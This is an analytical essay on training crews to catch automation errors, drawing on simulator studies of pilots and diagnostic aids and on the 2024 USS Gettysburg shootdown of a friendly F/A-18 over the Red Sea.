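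An earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, reversed the arrangement by having the aid give false diagnoses during training. People who had met these later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they did not monitor the cabin more closely when the aid was silent. Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function that has failed them. That matches the laboratory's warning that a surprise repeated in training becomes one more known fault. It is also some reassurance to those who fear that training with failures will make crews suspicious of everything, although Bahner and colleagues note that Muir and Moray had earlier found that distrust did spread from one function to another.

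During the first nine faults, when the aid was right, the students who would later reject its wrong diagnosis called up 89 per cent of the relevant readings on average, while those who would accept it called up 49 per cent. So the habit of checking matters, and a drilled check might well have helped some of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis. But a fifth of them had first called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Perhaps they did not know what the readings should have been, or perhaps they were looking for confirmation and found enough of it. Either way, calling up more readings would not have helped them, and an instructor who counted only whether trainees made the check would have passed them. They needed to decide beforehand what each reading should show if the diagnosis were true, and that takes a mental model.

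The proportion is only about three people, and nobody knows whether it would be the same in a larger group. It is still the most instructive result here for designing drills. A Patriot crew may complete a procedure perfectly without testing whether a track's label is correct, for example by querying the track and getting no reply, or by reading its speed without asking whether a missile could be flying at that speed.

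Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with such an aid before it failed, and whether it was the first or second failure they had met. Failures changed people's trust and checking more than correct recommendations did. This suggests that a few failures in training could outweigh a good deal of smooth running afterwards. But the smooth running in such experiments lasts only hours, so they don't show whether the lesson of a failure would last through months of it.

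### From a spacecraft cabin to a weapons crew

The participants in these experiments were mostly students with a few hours of training. A soldier who reaches the highest gunnery tables has had far more, and it is not obvious how that would change the results. Experienced operators know their procedures well, so they may have the spare attention for system knowledge that the overloaded Zurich students lacked. But they have also seen the computer be right far more often than any student has, which could make them less likely to doubt a false label. Burkolter and colleagues called for research on whether drill also works with experienced operators.

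Time is a more serious obstacle. Even the drill group needed 223 seconds to diagnose faults it had just rehearsed. A short-range ballistic missile arrives sooner than that, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute at most. Students could reason from an understanding of the system to a correct diagnosis in four or five minutes, but that does not show that a crew could do so in one. For weapons, the practical use of system knowledge may be to work out the answers beforehand, so that a crew only has to recognise a situation it has already thought through. Somebody then has to turn those answers into a short procedure and drill the crew in it.

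CAMS operators also have readings that do not depend on the aid, so those who call them up and understand them can prove a diagnosis wrong. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the radar that produced the false track was also the crew's main source of evidence about it. Training people to use independent evidence helps only when they have some, so the Berlin results look optimistic for a battery working alone.

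The stakes in the laboratory were low. A student who ordered the wrong repair lost a minute or so and could try again. By the last fault, every diagnosis the aid had given in the test had been right, so it was sensible to accept the next one. People might be more careful with lives at risk, but they might also be less careful if the display shows a missile coming towards them.

The Berlin researchers did not score how often people rejected a correct diagnosis. In CAMS, an unnecessary check takes only a little time. In air defence, if a crew holds fire on a real missile because its label looks odd, the missile can destroy a radar or hit an airfield full of people. A training method that made crews better at catching false labels might also make them worse at accepting true ones. To find out, a researcher would have to mix false labels with true ones that look strange and count both kinds of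 mistake.

The spacecraft cabin task had no adversary trying to deceive the operator. An enemy who learned that Patriot crews hold fire when a track behaves unlike its label would have a reason to make missiles behave that way. The students also worked alone, so they had no teammates to mislead them, as the altitude reports misled the captain of the Vincennes, or to point out what they had missed.

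## Airline pilots: practised emergencies and unexpected ones

Airline pilots rehearse the same few emergencies throughout their careers, in simulators that closely copy their own cockpits. Studies of pilots can therefore show the effects of years of drill, unlike studies of students who spend an afternoon with a simulated spacecraft cabin. Researchers have changed how these emergencies arise to test how much of the pilots' skill remains. Airliners also fly largely on automatic controls, so their pilots, like Patriot crews, spend much of their time supervising a computer.

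### What airlines drill

Airlines sort emergency steps by how long a crew can wait before taking them. Memory items are the few actions that pilots must perform at once, without looking anything up, such as putting on oxygen masks when the cabin loses pressure. Once the aircraft is under control, the crew find the right checklist in a handbook and work through the remaining steps. Pilots typically return to the simulator every six to twelve months, and an examiner watches them handle events such as an engine failure on take-off. Regulations require these checks to be standardised, which makes them fair but also predictable.

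A checklist helps only if the crew have recognised which problem they have and somebody has written a list for it. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that the number of possible states of an advanced aircraft is growing too fast for if-then checklists to cover them all. They predict that unexpected events will become rarer and more peculiar as automation improves. Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) also found faults in the lists themselves in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, written for NASA.

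Which emergencies pilots rehearse also matters. Simulator practice leads them to expect an engine failure when something goes wrong at high speed on the runway. But according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*, more than 96 per cent of the high-speed rejected take-offs in American records had other causes. Tyre failures are four times as likely as engine failures, and collisions with animals twice as likely. Airlines can reasonably reply that they drill engine failure, though uncommon, because a slow or wrong response can be disastrous.

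Sometimes the drill itself is wrong. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. For years, airlines taught pilots to apply full power and lower the nose as little as possible, to limit the loss of height. The Flight Safety Foundation describes this exercise as a "stylized kabuki dance", in which pilots had more trouble setting up the manoeuvre to examiners' satisfaction than recovering from it. Simulators of the time could not reproduce a real stall, so pilots practised only the approach to one, according to Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*.

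In February 2009, the captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407 responded to a stall warning near Buffalo, New York, by pulling the nose up, and the crash killed 50 people. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, a University of Otago thesis, interprets this as a startled pilot's instinct to pull away from the ground. Training that emphasised maintaining altitude may also have contributed, and one accident cannot show how much each mattered. The crash was one of two that led to changes in pilot training, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Under the FAA's current recovery procedure, pilots push the nose down before they consider power. Defenders of drill can argue that this change corrected a bad drill and is not evidence against drilling.

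### The same emergencies, unannounced

In 2013, Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published the best-known test of how well these drills transfer to unfamiliar situations. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots, nine captains and nine first officers, in a realistic 747 simulator. The pilots faced three emergencies they had practised many times: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and low-level wind shear, a sudden change of wind near the ground. Each emergency occurred once as it did in training and once in a form they had not rehearsed but might meet on a real flight.

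In the familiar form, all 18 pilots responded correctly, according to the press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). In the unfamiliar form, they often struggled or made critical errors. They also took longer to respond, varied far more from one another, and sometimes did not recognise what was happening. Geven argued that ordinary drills skip the step of recognising an emergency in one of its many forms. The pilots knew the responses but had practised them after a cue that indicated which one to use.

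Kinney points out that a stand-in filled the other seat in the experiment and acted only when asked, whereas real crews solve problems together. The researchers told the pilots that they were not assessing personal skill, which may have made the pilots try less hard. They also did not check how surprised the pilots were. None of these weaknesses explains the contrast between the two conditions very well, since the stand-in and the briefing were presumably the same in both.

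Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, controlled the comparison more tightly. Twenty airline pilots, with nearly 7,000 flying hours each on average, first reviewed the FAA's stall recovery procedure and practised it in the simulator. They then met the same stall twice. The researchers announced one of the stalls. Before the other, they told the pilots that a new part of the study, about disorientation, had begun, and asked them to look away from the displays and rate how sick they felt.

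The researchers checked four steps of the procedure, including whether the pilot pushed the nose down before doing anything else. When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots completed fewer of these steps, five of them three fewer, and nobody completed more. All of them still recovered without a dangerous loss of height or excessive speed. Surprise therefore disrupted the procedure but didn't prevent safe recovery, at least in a stall that left room for error. The pilots were also distracted, as Kinney objects, so the study cannot show how much of the disruption came from surprise alone. But surprises outside laboratories often catch people who are busy with something else, and several of the pilots said the distraction was realistic.

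Landman and colleagues could not rule out that pilots trained to full proficiency would cope with surprise, but an earlier American experiment by Jeffery Schroeder and his colleagues makes this less likely. They trained pilots on two kinds of stall. At the first attempt, 73 per cent applied the correct procedure, and the rest practised until they could. Then a strong tailwind stalled the aircraft during an approach, earlier than the pilots had been led to expect an event, and only 22 per cent applied the procedure. The study had no group that was warned of the tailwind stall, so part of the drop may be because that stall was harder.

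Kinney's own experiments suggest why this happens. She put students, private pilots and commercial pilots through engine failures and stalls in a basic simulator, with and without warning, and recorded their heart rates and eye movements. They performed worse without warning, but those with the strongest bodily reactions were not the ones who did badly. When the engine failed unexpectedly, pilots' gaze narrowed to a few things, and when the aircraft stalled unexpectedly, their gaze suggested that they had not recognised the stall. If the difficulty lies in recognising the emergency, training people to stay calm would address only part of it.

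### Practice with variety

In 2018 Annemarie Landman's group, with colleagues at Delft University of Technology, tested the obvious remedy. They used 20 airline pilots and a simulated Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propellers that few of them knew well. An aircraft with one failed engine is pulled to one side, and below a certain speed, 80 knots in this model, the controls can no longer hold it straight if the good engine is at full power. (*Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, a Delft record of what seems to be the same experiment, counts 21 pilots.)

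Both groups practised 14 short runs, which included engine failures on take-off and in flight, and rudder failures. Pilots in the predictable group knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond, and repeated the same run several times before moving on. Pilots in the varied group knew only that something would go wrong. Their failures came in mixed order, and the timing, wind and affected side varied. After the first run of each pair, the instructor told them what had failed and how to deal with it, and they tried another version.

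The main test then gave the pilots a new combination of what both groups had practised. One engine gradually lost more than half its power during take-off from an unfamiliar airport, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had to work out for themselves how to land, for instance by keeping their speed up or reducing power on the good engine.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
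|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | None | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Average time to name a false airspeed reading, in a separate test | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

Nine landings to two is a very large advantage for half an hour of practice, and chance would rarely produce it even in groups this small, though the true difference could still be much smaller. The pilots given varied practice did not name the engine failure any sooner, so their gain was a better grasp of how thrust, speed and control affect one another. When they lost control, three pilots in the predictable group added power, which made the loss of control worse.

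Three pilots in the varied group had lost control for a while during practice and may have learned from this what the test required. The result holds without them, but that possibility fits Klein and Pierce's argument for letting trainees fail.

The last row of the table is the most sobering for a supervisor of automation. It covers a separate test in which the airspeed display began to show too low a speed. A pilot could detect the error by comparing the display with the aircraft's pitch, its ground speed and the feel of the controls. Of the tests in these experiments, this comes closest to a machine that gives false information with apparent certainty. The small difference between the groups could easily be chance. The researchers had expected none, because neither group had practised anything of the kind, and they used the test to check that the groups were otherwise alike. Varied practice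 with failing engines taught pilots about failing engines but did not make them quicker to doubt an instrument.

The experiment also does not show that variety beats heavy drill. The predictable group's practice was short and did not bring them to proficiency, and the test came the same day. The pilots had flown professionally for about 17 years on average, so both groups already had the basics. The researchers left open when in training to introduce surprises and how many to include. Because they changed the variety, order and advance warning together, it is unclear which of these changes helped.

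### What repetition preserves

The best evidence for drill concerns memory and stress. Much military drill consists of overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after one can already do it correctly. In a 1992 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, James Driskell, Ruth Willis and Carolyn Copper found that overlearning moderately improves how well people retain a skill. They estimated that the benefit halves after about 19 days and is gone after five or six weeks. Extra repetitions at an annual check would therefore help little by the next one, but short refreshers every few weeks could maintain the benefit.

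Skills fade without use. Winfred Arthur and his colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles in 1998 and found almost no loss straight after training, but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. A person who was average at the end of training would by then perform worse than about 92 per cent of the original group. Physical and speed-based tasks held up better than mental and accuracy-based ones. These findings are a problem for advocates of both drill and adaptive expertise. A drilled sequence of switches should last longer than the reasoning needed to doubt a label, so an army that trains supervisors in adaptive expertise would have to keep repeating the training.

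*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) found that pilots kept their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. Whether they kept the mental skills needed to fly by hand seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. This is a reason to give weapons crews on long watches something to work out, such as what each track will do next, instead of only asking them to stay alert.

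Drill also protects performance under stress. Kinney reviews research, on divers among others, which indicates that performance suffers less from danger and pressure on well-learned tasks, probably because people recall them without effort. She also describes a study in which teams under time pressure abandoned recently learned methods for more familiar but less effective ones. If people under pressure fall back on what is most familiar, trainers have good reason to make the right response the most familiar one.

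Earl McKinney and Kevin Davis came closest to testing this on real emergencies by having experienced pilots rate the decisions described in US Air Force accident reports. The pilots in those accidents made the best decisions when they had deliberately practised the whole emergency, and in those cases more flying hours were also associated with better decisions. When a practised malfunction occurred inside a wider situation that was new, neither practice nor hours helped, and the more experienced pilots tended to make mistakes in choosing what to do. Accident reports are a skewed sample, since they seldom include emergencies that crews handled without damage. Still, the pattern matches the simulator experiments and suggests that drill stops helping at a fairly definite point, when the wider situation no longer resembles the one rehearsed.

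### Does variety cost more simulator time?

In the Delft experiment, both groups flew 14 runs and averaged just under 30 minutes at the controls, with no significant difference between them. They also enjoyed the practice equally. The varied group took longer to work out what had failed, and presumably the learning happened during that time.

For varied practice, someone has to write the variations and keep trainees from learning them in advance, and an instructor has to judge responses that no script prescribes. Trainees will also look worse during varied practice, which matters where an examiner scores them. A programme that already spends its simulator hours on required checks has little room to change how it uses them. NASA's *Training for Emergencies* quotes an anonymous airline employee who complained that "we certify our pilots, not train them", because the airline put two captains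 through a check together and rushed the events, a criticism that could also apply to a Patriot battalion.

Regulators have moved cautiously towards more varied training. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, advised varying the type and timing of events in training. By 2015 both the FAA and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, recommended including surprise in training for stalls and other losses of control. American airlines then had until March 2019 to add full stalls and similar upsets to their simulator programmes. This corrected the content of the old drill, in which pilots rehearsed the approach to a stall, but airlines can still make full-stall training just as predictable.

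Crews can also drill the response to surprise itself. *Startle Effect Management*, by Field, Boland and colleagues, describes a simple technique for crews to use when something startles them, and a session to teach it, which the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and the airline KLM developed for the European agency. One Dutch routine has four steps: take a deep breath and relax the shoulders, call out the basic flight readings, form a hypothesis about the problem, and then make a plan and carry it out. The steps are procedural drill, but carrying them out requires the beginnings of adaptive expertise. The danger in a cockpit is that a pilot performs the routine while the aircraft still needs flying, and at a missile console the routine might use up most of the available time.

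There is still little research on which of these methods makes flying safer. *Pilot Training Modalities in Aviation* (Szawranskyj and Choudhury, 2025) reviewed 22 studies from 2015 to 2024 and sorted them into six themes, from simulators to fatigue management, which leaves few studies on any one question.

### How far a cockpit resembles a console

The plainest difference is that pilots usually have more time than weapon supervisors. Pilots in the Delft experiment needed about 20 seconds to identify a failing engine and about two minutes to identify a false airspeed reading. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute at most. Some cockpit emergencies, such as an engine failure at take-off speed, are just as quick, and airlines drill these hardest. In most others, a pilot can stabilise the aircraft and then think through the problem.

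Pilots also get far better feedback than Patriot operators. An aircraft responds at once to the controls, so a pilot can test a hypothesis by moving the throttle and seeing what happens, and a pilot who misreads the aircraft usually finds out before landing. A Patriot operator cannot test a hypothesis about a track in this way.

For both airline pilots and missile crews, real emergencies are rare and the automation is nearly always right. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry working group on flight-deck automation found that pilots had gaps in their understanding of the systems and relied on them too much. The inquiries of 2003 found much the same among Patriot crews. The working group also saw clear evidence that flight crews had often caught problems before they became accidents. Pilots fly real aircraft several days a week and so learn how the machine normally behaves,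 an advantage few missile crews share.

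## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both jets were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The Gettysburg's crew mistook them for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement in Yemen. The two aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived.

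Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh oversaw the Navy's investigation, and the Navy published the 152-page report a year later with many of the conclusions blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the official findings in one sentence, which attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the group. That sentence does not mention equipment, but reporters who read the full report found a good deal about faulty equipment in it.

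### From the strike to the shots

The Truman had entered the Red Sea about a week earlier, and the Gettysburg followed on 18 December. The cruiser commanded air defence for the strike group (the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts). The carrier launched strikes on Yemen at about 17:00 on 21 December, according to Marine Corps Times, whose times all appear to be GMT.

The cruiser Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strike, and the air wing's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit involved. Investigators quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) found that members of the watch team did not understand when the strike would take place, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

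The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. The strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. As the jets landed, some radio messages went unanswered, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft was back on the carrier.

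At least two Super Hornets were still in the air, one of them a tanker that had just refuelled the other. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage until shortly before it fired because a helicopter was landing on the ship. A new watch was taking over in the combat information center, and the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, a surveillance aircraft, was malfunctioning. The two jets appeared on the cruiser's displays as unknown contacts, and the team decided they were cruise missiles. A jet coming in to land on a carrier flies towards the ships the crew is defending, much as the Tornado had descended towards a Patriot battery in 2003.

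The Gettysburg fired two missiles between 23:25 and 23:26. The tanker's crew thought the first was chasing a drone until it changed course towards them, and they ejected before it hit. The crew of the second jet saw the explosion, switched on their afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

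On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed at 23:25 that a supposed missile had a friendly symbol on the display. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who monitors the fighting for the admiral, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators also thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. That seems a lot to expect, because the cruiser fired the two missiles about a minute apart. The battle watch captain's delay is harder to excuse, because the cruiser might still have fired at the third aircraft.

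### Faults that the watch did not know about

The table lists the technical problems reported in the published accounts, the fullest of which is TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| System | What it should give the crew | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic identification | Replies to an encrypted query that only friendly aircraft can answer | It failed intermittently: old replies stayed on the display, and encrypted ones did not appear |
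| Link 16, a data link between ships and aircraft | A shared picture of tracks and orders | It had been failing for weeks, and it was down from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 that evening |
| Position messages sent over Link 16 | Each friendly aircraft's own report of where and what it is | The investigators listed a fault without explaining it publicly |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability | One radar picture combined from several ships and aircraft | The identification replies did not match up with it |
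| The cruiser's main radar | Tracks in every direction | The ship had reduced its coverage for the helicopter |
| The Hawkeye's radar | A view from above | It malfunctioned |

The Aviationist's article lists the identification and radar faults but says no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown. The Navy treated the faults as real, since it later paid to correct them.

The people on watch when the cruiser fired did not know that the identification system was malfunctioning, although several other crew members told the investigators that it failed frequently. The change of watch may partly explain why they had not heard. Crew members had also not reported the failures properly up the chain of command, and the strike group left them largely unaddressed. Business Insider adds that early in the deployment, months before the shootdown, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the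 equipment the Gettysburg used to work with other units.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in February 2025, before the Navy published anything. He wrote that the cruiser's software had arrived with faults nobody had disclosed to the crew, and that three kinds of message sometimes got stuck in it: encrypted identification replies, the aircraft's own position messages, and reports from the operators who recognise aircraft by their radar emissions. His details need caution because he relied on unnamed people who knew parts of the story. The investigation later confirmed problems with the first two kinds of message, which makes his claim about the third more credible.

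According to Eyer, the cruiser automatically queries a target before any shot, and its missile system will not fire at an aircraft that returns a valid encrypted reply. If he is right, the fault also disabled this safeguard. Operators who knew about the automatic check but not the fault would have had an extra reason to believe the target was hostile, because the system had not blocked the shot. The Patriot crew that killed the Tornado's airmen had been similarly misled when their own query went unanswered.

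The Gettysburg's systems failed to mark two friendly jets as friendly. This counts as an automation error because the machine did not act when it should have. People seem to have added to the error by mistaking an unknown contact for a missile, and the investigators treated the shot as the captain's decision. The case therefore falls between the Patriot shootdowns, in which the computer displayed a false missile, and the Vincennes shootdown, in which the computer's data were right.

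### Procedures and weak backup

Much of what the Navy published supports the case for drill. One officer told reporters that key members of the crew had "failed to execute" steps that would have prevented the shots. The investigators wrote that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", and faulted them for not giving "forceful backup", the Navy's term for challenging a colleague's mistake and persisting until the colleague responds.

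Eyer's account on Station HYPO describes three people who had evidence that the jet was friendly. One operator on the cruiser had received a valid encrypted reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, but did not stop the engagement when the jet reappeared, now identified as a missile. Another had recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer. A woman on the carrier said over the air-defence radio that the contact was a friend, but did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to act. All three could have prevented the shot without understanding the system any better. They needed a rehearsed way to make the captain hear what they knew, such as a fixed phrase that obliges everyone to hold fire until someone has checked. The Navy does have a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but commanders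 saw the danger too late to use it.

However, according to the investigators, the people on watch had already been "trained on, and certified" in backup. Either the training was poor, or people who could provide backup in an exercise did not do so under attack. More of the same training would help in the first case but might not in the second. Patriot crews in 2003 were also certified, but this turned out to mean less than their commanders assumed.

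The public version does not identify the steps the crew skipped, so it is hard to judge how much following them would have helped. Querying the contact again might have brought no reply, as before, because of the faulty equipment. Calling the carrier to ask whether all its jets were back would have been much more useful. The judgement that the crew had enough information also benefits from hindsight, because the information was spread across several ships and consoles and no one person may have had enough of it.

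### The belief that the systems worked

The investigators also attributed the shootdown to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and the identification system were working properly. This finding is the incident's strongest evidence for teaching crews how their equipment behaves. The investigators held Hodges responsible partly because he was in a position to understand and make up for both the faulty equipment and his team's lack of proficiency.

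An operator can know how a system works without knowing whether it is working at the moment. With a message from the previous watch, an operator would have known about the fault in a few seconds. Without one, an operator would have had to infer it from its symptoms. The investigators' list of symptoms, quoted by TWZ, includes out-of-date identification replies and tracks that spiralled across the display. An operator who understood how replies reach the display could have recognised from such symptoms that a missing reply meant little. Others might have learned to ignore the symptoms as normal for the display.

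Part of this knowledge could become a drill. At each change of watch, the incoming operator could find an aircraft known to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter, and check that the system identifies it correctly. But the fault on the Gettysburg was intermittent, so the system might have passed this check and failed ten minutes later. The operator would still have to understand that passing the check once doesn't mean the equipment will keep working, and the crew would need to know what to rely on instead. Just telling crews that identification equipment can fail would probably not help much, judging by the warned students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment.

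Eyer thinks the Navy has made this kind of understanding rarer to save money. He writes that operators once attended long schools that taught them to repair their systems at sea, whereas many now replace parts until something works, without much idea of what is wrong. He gives no figures, and a technician's ability to repair a system differs from a console operator's ability to doubt it. Still, someone who can diagnose a fault is more likely to notice and report one.

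The Gettysburg was also the first cruiser of its class to complete a deep modernisation with an upgraded air-defence suite, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. Hawley's team had found that each change to Patriot gave its crews more to learn, and the same may have been true of the Gettysburg's upgrade.

### Seven days out of 45

In the 45 days before the shootdown, the Gettysburg operated with its strike group for only seven. Over the whole deployment, the cruiser and the carrier were apart for nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the full group to two days because it was short of oilers, ships that refuel others at sea, on the American East Coast.

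Joint practice teaches a cruiser's crew how its particular air wing returns from a strike, how to recognise the voices on the radio, and how the admiral's staff reacts when somebody reports a doubt. Drill on one ship and deep knowledge of Aegis cannot teach these things. The watch team on the Gettysburg had to guess at all of them, and it wrongly guessed that the jets had already landed. The Federal Aviation Administration makes experienced controllers start a new apprenticeship when they change centres, probably for a similar reason.

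Two days of exercise instead of ten also seem to have left the staff too little room to develop adaptive expertise. A strike group official told the investigators that the staff never had the chance to find out that something did not work and try another method. They could only note "that's done, that's done, and move down the list". That describes training that certifies people without letting them learn from failure. More joint practice is a simple remedy but an expensive one, because each day ties up a carrier, its aircraft and several warships, and burns fuel for all of them. A desktop trainer costs far less, but a crew cannot use it to get to know its own air wing.

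### What no individual training would have cured

Better individual training would not have brought the Gettysburg into the planning of the strike, sent the briefing to every unit, repaired the Hawkeye's radar or removed the software faults. One officer told reporters that the identification problem existed "across the board", not only on cruisers, so other well-trained crews were exposed to it too.

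Manning is another limit, because a fleet with empty posts cannot easily spare sailors for longer schools. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that a senior official acknowledged about 18,000 of the Navy's posts at sea were empty. He was answering a question about the Truman's later collision with a merchant ship, so the figure does not show that the Gettysburg was short of people. The investigators also noted that fatigue may have played a part.

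Eyer claims that the cruiser performed badly in its training before deployment and was certified anyway because the Navy has too few such ships to hold one back. The Navy's position, according to the senior official, is that commanders certify only units that are properly manned, trained and equipped. The investigators found that watchstanders on the ship and in the wider force lacked proficiency, which casts some doubt on the Navy's position but does not prove Eyer's account of why the ship was certified.

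Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted some of the blame when he signed off on the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group, and that an accurate assessment would have led to more questioning and better backup. But the investigators placed most of the responsibility on Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrote that he had little awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Some reports say the Navy relieved him, but Eyer describes an ordinary change of command.

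### Patriot against Aegis

A month before the shootdown, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), which presents the Navy as the service that had taught its crews to rely on their own judgement. The paper argues that automation bias comes from the user, the design of the system, and the organisation that decides how people use it. It illustrates the organisation's part with Patriot and Aegis because the two weapons have nearly the same manual and automatic modes, so if their crews treat them differently, the likely reason is how the Army and Navy run them.

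The study describes the Army as biased towards the system. Besides the rote training and the trust left over from 1991, it cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default. The Navy, in contrast, appears as biased towards the human. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 also warned that the identification equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues do not claim that the Navy's way is safe. They discuss the Vincennes as a case in which sceptical training did not prevent a disaster under stress. (They write that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian, which goes further than the Navy's investigators did.)

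The Gettysburg case weakens the contrast. Breaking Defense reports that the investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is close to what the inquiries of 2003 found among Patriot crews. A service can write scepticism into its manuals and still have crews who believe their displays. One could reply that the Gettysburg's crew failed to live up to the Navy's approach, since they didn't follow procedures or back one another up. One ship is also a small sample, since more than 30 Navy surface warships had taken part in the fighting, and Business Insider calls this the most serious friendly-fire incident of the Red Sea campaign. In February 2024 a German warship had fired at an American drone by mistake, and its missiles failed to reach the drone only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

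The study's evidence about the Navy is weaker than its evidence about the Army because it comes from staffing, doctrine and training documents, not from any measure of how much Aegis crews trusted the system. Its quotations also support the contrast between the two services less clearly than Kahn and colleagues suggest. Under the 1991 manual, a ship should send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that had fully absorbed this advice would distrust the equipment but could still have fired on the Super Hornets. The manual also urges sailors to train until their actions are "almost second nature", which supports drill.

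The comparison also treats the Navy's use of several people to identify each track as an advantage. On the Gettysburg, most of these people relied on the same faulty identification system, and according to Eyer, the few who had other evidence did not get it to the captain.

The study's broader claim still holds, since the cruiser's exclusion from the planning, its unreported faults and its weeks away from the carrier all resulted from how the organisation worked. Kahn and colleagues recommended that organisations set standards for how well users understand a system, and review their policies whenever the technology changes. Both seem like good advice for a newly modernised cruiser whose crew did not know its identification system was failing.

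### What the Navy changed

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, slightly less than the price of the lost jet, which Business Insider puts at roughly $60 million. Officials told reporters they had found several software problems during two years of fighting, and that the contractors were still working on the fix for the identification fault.

The Navy also began 15 initiatives across its combat training organisation, led by its development centre for surface and mine warfare. Officials did not describe them in the press accounts, so it is unclear whether they add repetition, teach crews how their systems fail or give ships more time together. A crew could practise for the Gettysburg's situation cheaply if an instructor disabled the identification replies partway through a simulated battle without telling anyone, then had friendly jets fly home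 while the replies were off. The public record does not show whether the Navy does this.

A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is supposed to make sure that lessons from mishaps reach future training, and Hakimzadeh recommended sending his report to dozens of Navy units and commands. Officials declined to name the people they had disciplined, but this probably matters less for training than the blacked-out conclusions, since other crews cannot learn from a missed step they aren't allowed to read about. The units on the distribution list may have received a fuller version.

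It will be hard to tell which of these changes works. The Navy corrected the software and changed the training during the same period, and friendly-fire incidents are so rare that a few years without one would prove little. In October 2026 the Navy reported its highest number of serious aircraft and ship accidents in a decade (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*). That total covers every kind of serious accident, so it doesn't measure whether air-defence crews have become better at catching their systems' mistakes.
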